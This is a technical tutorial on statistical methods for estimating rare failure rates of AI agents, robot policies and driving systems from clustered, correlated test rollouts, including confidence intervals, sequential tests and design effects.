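# Estimating rare failure rates from correlated agent rollouts

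## What is being estimated, and what an error bar promises

The failure rate of an automated agent is the probability that one complete run, under stated conditions, ends badly. The agent may be a neural network that moves a robot arm, a driving system in a simulator, or a language model that edits software. In each case, engineers start by running the agent many times and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. They then add an error bar to account for chance.

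That error bar is hard to get right, partly because good agents seldom fail, which leaves few failures to count and sometimes none. The runs are also rarely independent, because testers repeat the same starting situations, reuse the same random numbers and run everything on one version of the software. The usual error bar is unreliable for small counts and is calculated as if the runs were independent, so it can be several times too narrow. That is a serious fault if someone uses it to decide whether the agent is safe enough to release.

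### Terms

Most of the examples come from three tests. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm made 20 attempts to fit a control unit into a fixture, four at each of five placements of the parts. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) sent simulated cars through a gap between two parked cars, three times at each of twelve widths. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had language models try to resolve each of 500 issues from public software projects ten times.

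| Term | Robot arm | Simulated car | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: the whole system under test | the trained policy that controls the arm | the driving network | the model plus its scaffold, the program that gives it tools |
| Rollout, or episode: one complete run from a starting state to an end | one attempt to fit the unit | one drive along the route | one attempt at one issue |
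| Failure: the outcome that counts against the agent | stuck on one stage for 30 seconds | contact with a parked car | the project's tests do not pass |
| Scene: the starting situation or task | one placement of the parts | one width of gap | one issue |
| Seed: a number that fixes a random choice | training seed: the network's initial weights | traffic seed: how other cars appear | sampling seed: which words the model picks |
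| Opponent: another party whose behaviour is part of the conditions | a second arm at the same bench | an oncoming car at a junction | a simulated user who comments on the work |
| Cluster: rollouts that share something which affects failure | the four attempts at one placement | the three drives at one width | the ten attempts at one issue |

An opponent need not be hostile, and a test may have no opponent at all. Estimating a failure rate requires a yes-or-no rule for what counts as a failure, and a benchmark's own score may not supply one. For example, when the gap between parked cars was too narrow to pass, a driving agent that pushed through anyway averaged 52.2 on the standard driving score, while the agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

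### What a seed fixes

A statement that results cover "three seeds" is ambiguous, because "seed" can mean at least four different numbers. A scene seed sets the starting layout. A simulator seed drives traffic or other noise during the run. A sampling seed governs a model that picks its next word or movement partly at random. A training seed shapes the agent itself, so changing it means testing a different agent. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a comparison of robot policies, distinguishes its rollout seeds, which set the scene, from its training seeds. *SuperSuit* (2026) trained each robot policy from a single seed and warns that its intervals therefore leave out variation between training runs.

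Fixing a seed removes only the randomness generated from that seed, which may be very little. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene twice with the same traffic seed in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, where the physics engine diverged. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), which used a different simulator, differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic were enough to shift the car's first plan by a few centimetres, and feedback between plan and response amplified the shift.

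Language models behave in much the same way. Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where a model should always take its most probable next word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent at that setting resolved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the issues across ten runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one of two runs at temperature 0 and failed in the other.

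In other setups, fixing the seed removes nearly all variation between runs. Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, a simulator that reproduced its runs bit for bit on their machines, so repeated runs differed only through the policy's random choices. If the policy had also been deterministic, the repeats would have been identical. Scores can also barely vary when the seed changes. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop-computer tasks under five task seeds, and on 48 of the tasks it earned the same score all five times. For estimating how the agent would do on other tasks, those 250 runs provide little more information than one run per task would.

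### Two failure rates

Suppose a robot works in a warehouse where half the aisles are clear and half are cluttered. It fails on 1% of trips down a clear aisle and 9% of trips down a cluttered one, so over the whole warehouse it fails 5% of the time. A tester who knows none of this picks two aisles at random and runs the robot a million times in each.

The tester now knows the failure rate in those two aisles to within 0.04 of a percentage point. This is the fixed-list rate, which covers only the scenes on the list. It is 1% if both aisles are clear (probability 1/4), 5% if one is clear and the other cluttered (1/2), and 9% if both are cluttered (1/4). The tester's estimate of the population rate, which is 5% for the whole warehouse, could still be off by several percentage points. Testing more aisles would reduce that uncertainty, but another million trips down the same two would not.

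*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the broader population of similar questions, needs a wider interval because the interval has to account for which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

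The two intervals can differ greatly in width. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on each of 26 engineering design tasks, and the mean score was 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval was 0.305 to 0.326 with the task list held fixed. When the calculation also allowed for the choice of tasks, the same 78 runs gave an interval of 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide. *BC-Bench* (2026) reports a 95% interval that covers reruns on a fixed set of coding tasks, while *AgentHPOBench* (2026) reports one for agents that ran only once, which covers the choice of tasks but not reruns. Both papers state what their intervals cover, because a reader could not tell from the numbers alone.

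Which rate matters depends on the decision. An engineer checking whether last night's software change broke anything can use the rate on the fixed list. Someone deciding whether to release needs the population rate, which is harder to estimate.

An error bar also assumes that the tested scenes resemble those the agent will meet in use, which no formula can check. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another, where users bring the harder task three times out of four. Its success rate in use is 35%. A benchmark that gave the two tasks equal weight would estimate 50%, and more attempts would only narrow the error bar around that figure. Many test sets are deliberately unrepresentative. Bulat and colleagues chose their twelve gap widths to find where each agent's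 behaviour changes, and at four of them the right response was to stop. An average over those widths is therefore not a forecast for city streets.

### Standard error, interval, coverage

The standard error of an estimated failure rate is the standard deviation of the estimate across many repetitions of the experiment. Each repetition must draw new scenes if the target is the failure rate in the population of scenes, but must reuse the same scenes if the target is the rate on a fixed list.

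A 95% confidence interval is a range that comes from a procedure meant to capture the true value in 95% of such repeats. Coverage is the share of repeats in which the procedure does capture it, which can be far from 95%. In the warehouse, when the tester has one aisle of each kind, a 95% interval that treats all two million trips as independent extends about 0.03 of a percentage point either side of the estimate and nearly always contains the true 5%. When both aisles are of the same kind, the interval never contains it, so its coverage for the population rate is a little under half.

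Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true failure rate over many uses, not the probability that any one interval contains it. A credible interval does give that probability, but it requires the analyst to choose a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the test. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), on robot policies, uses a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test. When there are few failures, the choice of prior can change the interval considerably. A prior also does not correct for the conditions that rollouts share. The same paper treats each rollout as an independent trial, and acknowledges that this is not strictly true when it pools different tasks.

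### The naive formula and its assumptions

Score each rollout 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the true failure rate is $p$, one such score has variance $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent scores add, so the total over $n$ rollouts has variance $np(1-p)$, and dividing the total by $n$ leaves the observed rate with variance $p(1-p)/n$. Since $p$ is unknown, the observed rate $\hat p$ takes its place:

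$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The naive 95% interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for language model tests, assuming the questions are drawn independently from a much larger unseen pool. For rare failures, $1-\hat p$ is close to 1, so the standard error divided by the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures. With four failures, the relative standard error is about 50%, whether they came from 400 rollouts or 40,000.

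The derivation assumed independence when it added the variances. Miller warns that pooling several answers to one question breaks this assumption. Pooling several rollouts from one scene breaks it too. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. The set-up can also introduce sharing that is easy to miss. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a test of robot hands, runs 20 episodes under each changed condition, such as new lighting, but takes the continuous settings from five seeds, each used four times. A later section calculates how much such sharing reduces precision.

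The rollouts must also come from one population, meaning the same agent under the same mix of conditions. Changing software or hardware partway through can break this requirement without anyone noticing, which is why Bulat and colleagues never pool results from different versions of Isaac Sim. Selecting which results to report also breaks it. *SuperSuit* tested three saved versions of each policy and reported the best, which it acknowledges biases the success rates upward.

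The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the normal approximation works well for benchmarks with thousands of examples but poorly for those with fewer than a few hundred. For rare failures even thousands may not be enough, because its accuracy depends on the number of failures, and the distribution is lopsided when there are only a handful. With zero failures the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, but Milletarì and Kundu caution that this does not show that the true rate is zero. The next section covers intervals that handle small counts better.

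The formula also assumes that $n$ was fixed before the test began. Suppose a tester instead runs an agent until it first fails, then reports one failure divided by the number of rollouts. If the true failure rate is 1%, that estimate averages about 4.7%. For people who monitor a system continuously, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals whose guarantee holds no matter how often they check the results or when they stop.

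Finally, the scoring has to be accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 rollouts are failures, a true rate of 0.1%. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of the successful rollouts adds about 100 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 10 failures, the reported rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the reported rate as $f + (t-f)\,p$, where $p$ is the true failure rate, $f$ is the judge's false alarm rate and $t$ is the share of real failures it catches. In practice, a judge's false alarm rate can be much higher than 1%. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a model that checked 855 pairs of responses for breaches of confidentiality caught 61 of the 62 real breaches and raised 95 false alarms, so it flagged 18% of the pairs when only 7% contained breaches. Analysts who know $f$ and $t$ can solve for $p$. But if $p$ is 0.1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points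 in $f$ is as large as $p$ itself. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a judge's error rates can also depend on the behaviour it is judging, so a correction estimated on one agent may not be accurate for another.

Automatic checks are sometimes wrong too. In the robot benchmark behind *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of 200 scenes registered a success about 0.3 seconds in, before the policy had meaningfully acted, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

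### The 400-episode example

The following sections use one small constructed dataset. An agent ran 20 times in each of 20 scenes, for a total of 400 rollouts. It failed 8 times, an observed failure rate of 2%. Six failures were in a single scene, two other scenes had one each, and the remaining 17 had none.

We assume the testers chose the number of rollouts, 400, in advance and scored every one correctly. The remaining difficulties are that the failures are few and heavily concentrated in one scene. We will try each method on these same numbers.

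## Intervals for a few failures in independent rollouts

The 400-episode example has eight failures, six of them in one scene. This section ignores that clustering and treats the rollouts as independent, because so few failures can make an interval inaccurate even without clustering. The naive (Wald) 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 3.4%. Better intervals start at about 1% and end between 3.7% and 3.9%.

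### Why the Wald interval fails near zero

The width of the Wald interval depends on the observed failure rate. If a test happens to produce too few failures, the estimate and its standard error are both too small, so the interval is too low and too narrow. Suppose the true rate is 2% and each test has 400 rollouts. In 9.7% of tests, the agent fails four times or fewer, and the whole interval is below 2%. The whole interval is above 2% in fewer than 1% of tests. Coverage is therefore 89.5% instead of 95%, and nearly all the misses make the agent look safer than it is.

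The interval is also symmetric around the estimate, so near zero it can include negative failure rates, which are impossible. One failure in 400 gives an interval from −0.2% to 0.7%, and the lower limit is still negative with two or three failures. With no failures, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of how well language models use tools.

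More rollouts help only if they produce more failures. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, 61% of 100-rollout tests have no failures and give an interval containing only zero, so coverage is 39%.

### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. Take any candidate failure rate $p$ and work out the standard error that the estimate would have if $p$ were true. Keep $p$ if the observed rate lies within $z = 1.96$ of those standard errors:

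$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

This check is the score test, and collecting every rate that passes it is what statisticians mean by "inverting" the test. The limits are the two roots of a quadratic in $p$. For $k$ failures, so that $\hat p = k/n$, they are:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For 8 failures in 400, the formula gives 2.46% plus or minus 1.44 points, or 1.0% to 3.9%. The centre is close to the failure rate after adding two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes to the data. The second term under the root keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when $\hat p$ is zero, and both limits always stay between 0 and 100%. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* uses the Wilson interval for its 195 robot scenes because it works well for rates near zero. The interval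 is approximate, however, and its coverage can drop below 95%.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson (1934) dropped the normal approximation and used the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of failures. Their upper limit is the failure rate at which a result as low as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the rate at which a result as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. With $k$ failures in $n$ rollouts:

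$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025$$

For 8 failures in 400 rollouts, the limits are 0.9% and 3.9%. If the true rate is 3.9% or more, the chance of seeing 8 or fewer failures is at most 2.5%.

Whatever the true rate is, this interval covers it at least 95% of the time, because the interval falls entirely below the rate at most 2.5% of the time and entirely above it at most 2.5% of the time. Coverage is usually above 95% because failure counts are whole numbers, so the probability in each tail is seldom exactly 2.5%.

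### Intervals from a beta posterior

A Bayesian analysis updates a prior with the data. A beta prior, with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, is convenient here because the probability of the data is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with parameters $a+k$ and $b+n-k$, so the prior acts like $a$ extra failures and $b$ extra successes. The middle 95% of this new distribution is a 95% credible interval.

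The uniform prior has $a=b=1$. For 8 failures in 400 rollouts, it gives a Beta(9, 393) posterior and an interval of 1.0% to 3.9%. The Jeffreys prior has $a=b=\tfrac12$ and puts more weight near 0 and 100%. Harold Jeffreys designed it so that the answer would be the same whether the analyst works with the failure rate, its logarithm or its odds. For the same data, it gives a Beta(8.5, 392.5) posterior and an interval of 0.9% to 3.7%.

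The choice of prior hardly matters with eight failures, but it does matter with one failure in 400 rollouts, where the posterior mean is 0.50% under the uniform prior and 0.37% under the Jeffreys prior.

Clopper-Pearson limits are also beta quantiles. The lower limit comes from Beta(8, 393) and the upper limit from Beta(9, 392). Each parameter of the Jeffreys posterior is the average of the corresponding two, and the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson one. Unlike Clopper-Pearson intervals, 95% credible intervals guarantee 95% coverage only on average over failure rates drawn from the prior. For any one rate, coverage can be higher or lower.

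The coverage figures below are exact binomial calculations for 400 independent rollouts.

| Method | 95% interval, 8 failures in 400 | Coverage if the true rate is 2% | Coverage if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.63% to 3.37% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Wilson | 1.02% to 3.90% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.87% to 3.90% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 1.03% to 3.89% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
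| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.95% to 3.74% | 92.6% | 98.4% |

### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

No ordinary interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. A test of 400 rollouts has only 401 possible results, so coverage jumps up and down as the true rate moves past the end of one interval or another. Some statisticians want coverage of at least 95% at every rate, while others accept dips below 95% at some rates if coverage averages about 95%, because the intervals are then shorter.

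*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* by Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) makes the classic case for the second camp. They showed that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic even in large samples, and recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small ones. They thought Clopper-Pearson too conservative unless coverage must be guaranteed to reach the nominal level. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and call Clopper-Pearson overly conservative.

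The objection is that a tester usually has one agent with one failure rate, so good coverage at other rates doesn't help them. The dips in coverage can also be large. One failure in 400 rollouts gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.044%. If the true rate is just under that, the interval misses it whenever the agent fails at all, which happens in 16% of tests, so coverage is 84%.

That dip is fairly harmless for safety, because the interval is too high and makes the agent look worse than it is. The guarantee also adds little width in the running example, where Clopper-Pearson is about 5% wider than Wilson and has almost the same upper limit. For one failure in 10 rollouts, it is about 15% wider. So Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice for a single claim that an agent is safe enough, while Wilson is a sensible default for a table of many small experiments.

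### When to use a one-sided bound

Showing that an agent fails less than, say, 4% of the time requires only an upper bound on its failure rate. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while a one-sided 95% upper bound allows the full 5% at the top and is therefore tighter. For 8 failures in 400 rollouts, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound falls from 3.9% (two-sided) to 3.6% (one-sided).

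A claim that the failure rate is below a given limit calls for the one-sided bound. A two-sided interval is better for describing an agent or checking whether it has become better or worse, since errors in both directions then matter. The analyst has to choose the method before seeing the data, because the choice can determine whether the agent passes. If the limit were 3.7%, the agent would pass on the one-sided bound and fail on the two-sided interval. Reports that call a bound "one-sided" should also give its confidence level, because the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a 97.5% one-sided bound.

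### How the methods did in simulation

Bowyer and colleagues compared these intervals on simulated language model tests with independent questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets, and measured each method's coverage. They repeated the experiment five times with new random seeds.

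Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation covered the true value 92.5% of the time. Wilson and uniform-prior intervals came close to their stated coverage even in small datasets. Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

The ordinary bootstrap also did badly. It draws new datasets from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their failure rates as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws each time, and more would not have fixed the problem, because a redraw can only contain failures that the original sample contained. If the sample has no failures, neither does any redraw, and the interval has zero width, like the Wald interval.

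The experiment is less informative about rare failures than its size suggests. When true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only about 2 in 100 agents have a failure rate under 2%, so the average coverage mostly reflects agents that fail often. For 100 independent rollouts at a true failure rate of 2%, direct calculation gives coverage of 87% for the Wald interval and 95% for the Wilson interval. At 0.5%, coverage is 39% for Wald and 91% for Wilson. Bowyer and colleagues also ran tests at fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, but the lowest failure rate in those tests was 5%.

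The simulation also favours the uniform prior because it draws the true rates from that same distribution, which guarantees that the credible intervals have the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from narrower distributions instead, the credible intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the sample size grew.

### What 10, 50 or 100 trials can show

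Robotics papers often use very few trials, since someone may have to reset the scene by hand after each one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands. In that survey, 39 papers reported the number of real trials behind each rate. The most common number was 10 and the median was 15. Another 19 papers reported experiments on a real robot without giving the number of trials.

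Suppose a robot fails in a tenth of its trials. The Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 1.8% to 40% with 10 trials, from 4.3% to 21% with 50, and from 5.5% to 17% with 100. With only ten trials, we can tell that the policy isn't hopeless, but not whether the robot is fairly reliable or fails a third of the time.

Abuelsamen recommends about 100 real trials per reported rate, which puts the interval's limits within ten percentage points of its centre in the worst case, a success rate near 50%. That is precise enough for a robot that fails half the time but too coarse for one that fails 2% of the time, where two failures in 100 trials give an interval from 0.6% to 7%. To get limits that differ from the estimate by no more than about half its value, a tester needs around 15 failures, which takes roughly 750 rollouts at a failure rate of 2% and more than 15,000 at 0.1%.

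The same arithmetic applies when successes are the rare outcome. *DynamicManip* (2026) tested policies for handling moving objects 100 times per setting in simulation, and its lowest success rates have Wilson intervals of 0 to 4% and 1 to 8%. *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, ran ten trials on each of 66 tasks and recorded 29 successes in 660 trials, so at least 37 tasks had no successes. It computes intervals by redrawing ten outcomes per task at that task's observed rate. Tasks with no successes therefore add nothing to the width, even though the paper warns that 0 out of 10 does not mean a true rate of zero.

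Comparing two policies is harder than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. According to Abuelsamen, with 20 trials per policy, a gap of 20 percentage points between two success rates is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of a difference. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), one policy lifted the lid off a dish in 20 of 30 trials and another in 10 of 30. Their Wilson intervals, 49 to 81% and 19 to 51%, overlap slightly, but a standard test of the difference still gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time.

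### Stopping when a failure appears

If a tester runs the agent until it has failed a set number of times, the number of rollouts is random, so the interval is calculated differently.

Suppose the 400-episode test had been set to stop at its eighth failure, and that failure came on rollout 400. The data would look the same, but 8/400 would be biased upwards, because the test always ends on a failure. The unbiased estimate after $r$ failures in $N$ rollouts is $(r-1)/(N-1)$, here 7/399 or 1.75%. The lower limit of the exact 95% interval stays at 0.9%, but the upper limit falls from 3.9% to 3.6%, because it now depends on the chance of no more than seven failures in the first 399 rollouts.

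The stopping rule matters most when the test ends at the first failure. If that failure comes on rollout 50, the usual Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 1 in 50 is 10.6%, but the limit that allows for the stopping rule is 7.3%. The unbiased estimate is useless here because it is zero whenever the first failure comes after the first rollout.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior would get the same interval under either stopping rule, because the probability of the data is proportional to $p^8(1-p)^{392}$ in both cases. The Jeffreys prior would give a different interval under each rule, because its formula depends on the design of the experiment. Many Bayesians regard getting the same interval as an advantage, because the agent did the same things whatever the tester intended, but the interval's coverage over repeated tests still depends on the stopping rule.

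### Sequential tests for comparing robot policies

People more often run a batch, look at the result, and add trials if it is inconclusive. Each look is another chance to mistake noise for a finding. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of equally good policies and repeated Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, after every trial. The false positive rate exceeded the test's 5% limit.

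The proposed alternative, STEP, is a sequential test, so it accounts for repeated looks at the results. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and a total false positive risk, which STEP divides evenly over the trials. Before the trials begin, STEP works out which combinations of success counts would justify stopping at each point. It includes as many combinations as it can without exceeding the risk allowed by that point, whatever success rate the two policies would share if they were equally good.

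STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. In one comparison, two policies folded a towel in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. Small differences took far more trials. STEP still could not tell apart two policies with success rates of 59% and 68% after 100 trials of each, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that this would take a budget of 500. The comparison most like a rare-failure problem was a simulated block-stacking task on which the two policies succeeded 0% and 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials of each, and the two older methods needed 329 and 417.

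Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a second test, N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit. It keeps a running measure of evidence $X$ that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_1$ for the new policy and $r_0$ for the old one, it updates

$$X \leftarrow X\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\bigr)$$

where $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that may depend on past results but not on the current pair. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every trial and declare the new policy better as soon as $X$ reaches 20, with a false positive risk of at most 5%. With $\xi = 0.5$, for example, that takes eight wins for the new policy with no losses.

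On existing data from robot manipulation tasks, sequential tests that scored each trial as a success or failure needed 25–35% fewer trials than fixed batches of 200 per policy and task in simulation, and 16–25% fewer than fixed batches of 50 on hardware. With partial credit, the savings rose to about 70% in simulation and about 45% on hardware. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to ranking several policies. It passes the error allowance from each settled comparison to the remaining ones, and it needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods.

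Savings on that scale are unlikely for rare failures. When rollouts are scored only as success or failure, $X$ changes only when one policy fails and the other doesn't. If the old policy fails 2% of the time and the new one 1%, about 97% of the pairs leave $X$ unchanged. Even with the best constant weight, the test would need roughly 1,700 rollouts of each policy on average.

These tests depend on independent trials as much as the fixed-size intervals do. The N-SCORE paper says its methods rely "crucially" on independent data from an unchanging distribution, and STEP makes the same assumption. But the towel-folding test ran ten trials from each of five starting positions. If the question is how well the robot folds towels from other positions, the 50 trials provide a sample of only five positions.

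## How shared scenes and seeds reduce the information in a test

The more the towel-folding robot's failure rate varies between starting positions, the less we can learn about other positions from its 50 attempts at five of them. If the robot fails equally often from every position, the attempts are as informative as 50 independent ones. If it always succeeds from some positions and always fails from others, they are only as informative as five, one for each position tested. Most tests fall between these extremes.

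### Variance between scenes and within them

Suppose scene $i$ has failure probability $p_i$. Across the population of scenes, these probabilities have mean $p$, which is the population failure rate, and variance $\sigma_b^2$. A tester picks $S$ scenes at random and runs the agent $m$ times in each. Given $p_i$, the rollouts in scene $i$ are independent. But a failure suggests that the scene is hard, and therefore that further failures are more likely there than elsewhere.

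The law of total variance splits the variance of the observed rate $\hat p$ into two parts. The first comes from the choice of scenes. The average of the $S$ scene probabilities changes from one choice to another, with variance $\sigma_b^2/S$. The second comes from chance within the scenes. A single rollout in scene $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. If $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of that quantity over the population, the mean of $Sm$ rollouts has within-scene variance $\sigma_w^2/(Sm)$. Together:

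$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Sm}$$

More rollouts per scene reduce only the second part. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of this form for robots that open doors and drawers in an IKEA shelf unit, where a seed fixes the layout of the shelf. The paper calls the first part, $\sigma_b^2/S$, a floor because only more layouts can lower it. If the target is the rate on a fixed list of scenes, this floor disappears.

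### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

The chance that two rollouts in the same scene both fail is the average of $p_i^2$, which equals $p^2+\sigma_b^2$. Their covariance is therefore $\sigma_b^2$. One rollout in a randomly chosen scene has variance $p(1-p)$, which is also $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the intraclass correlation:

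$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ between rollouts in the same scene is 0 if every scene has the same failure rate, and 1 if every scene either always fails or never does. If the overall failure rate is $p$, then after one failure, the chance that the next rollout in that scene also fails is $p+\rho(1-p)$. When failures are rare, this is close to $\rho$, unless $\rho$ is tiny too.

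Writing the variance in terms of $\rho$ gives:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Sm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction is the naive variance, and the bracket is the design effect. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of rollouts divided by the design effect. It cannot exceed $S/\rho$, however often the agent repeats the same scenes.

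A small correlation can therefore greatly reduce the information in a test when $m$ is large. In the warehouse with failure rates of 1% in clear aisles and 9% in cluttered ones, $\rho$ is only 0.034. But a million trips down each of two aisles gives a design effect of about 33,700, so the two million trips provide about as much information as 59 independent ones.

If scenes have unequal numbers of rollouts, $m$ becomes $\sum m_i^2/\sum m_i$, an average that gives large clusters more weight. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, notes that this substitution is valid only if cluster size is unrelated to the outcome. Testers would violate that condition by rerunning scenes where an agent has just failed.

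### The beta-binomial model

Calculating the probability of a particular set of results requires a full distribution for the scene failure rates, not just their variance. The usual choice is a beta distribution. In the previous section, a beta distribution described an analyst's uncertainty about one rate, but here it describes real differences between scenes. Each scene's rate comes from Beta($a$, $b$), and its number of failures in $m$ rollouts is then binomial. The combined distribution of the count is the beta-binomial. The scene rates have mean $p = a/(a+b)$ and variance $p(1-p)/(a+b+1)$, so

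$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

When $a+b$ is small, most scenes have rates near 0 or 1 and the correlation is high. As $a+b$ grows, the scenes' rates become more similar.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, applied this model to language models that judge whether an answer is correct. Seven models rated each answer ten times under each of three prompts. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between ratings of the same answer was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even unlimited ratings would have carried no more information than two independent ones. Asking the same model to score a rollout again is therefore a weak check on its first score.

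Ignoring the correlation also made the error bars unreliable. Zhang and Martinez estimated how often each judge accepted a wrong answer. When their model treated a judge's ratings as independent, its 95% intervals missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. The intervals from a beta-binomial model, which allows for correlation, contained that value in 19 of the 21 combinations that used the balanced question set.

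### The 400-episode example

The observed failure rates in the 20 scenes are 30% in one, 5% in two and zero in the other 17. Their variance is 0.0046, but some of that is chance, because each rate comes from only 20 rollouts. The estimated within-scene variance is 0.0161, which contributes 0.0161/20, or 0.0008. Subtracting it leaves about 0.0038 for the variance between scenes (a later section covers such estimates in more detail). So:

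$$\rho \approx \frac{0.0038}{0.0038+0.0161} \approx 0.19, \qquad 1+19\rho \approx 4.6, \qquad \frac{400}{4.6} \approx 87$$

For estimating the population rate, the 400 rollouts give about as much information as 87 independent ones. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the naive formula's 0.70 is far too small. For the fixed-list rate, the standard error is 0.63 points, so the naive figure is slightly too large. As a rough guide, the Wilson interval for a 2% failure rate widens from 1.0%–3.9% with 400 independent rollouts to 0.5%–7.6% with 87.

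A beta distribution with the same mean and correlation has $a \approx 0.085$ and $b \approx 4.2$. In that population, about two thirds of scenes fail less than once in 1,000 rollouts, while about 6% fail in more than 10% of rollouts. In a test of 20 such scenes, an average of 17 would have no failures, which matches the result here. After one failure, the next rollout in the same scene would have a 21% chance of failing.

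These results depend heavily on the one scene that had six failures. Without it, the estimate of $\rho$ from the other 19 scenes is about zero. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, warns that estimates of $\rho$ are often very imprecise when there are few clusters. The figure of 87 could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

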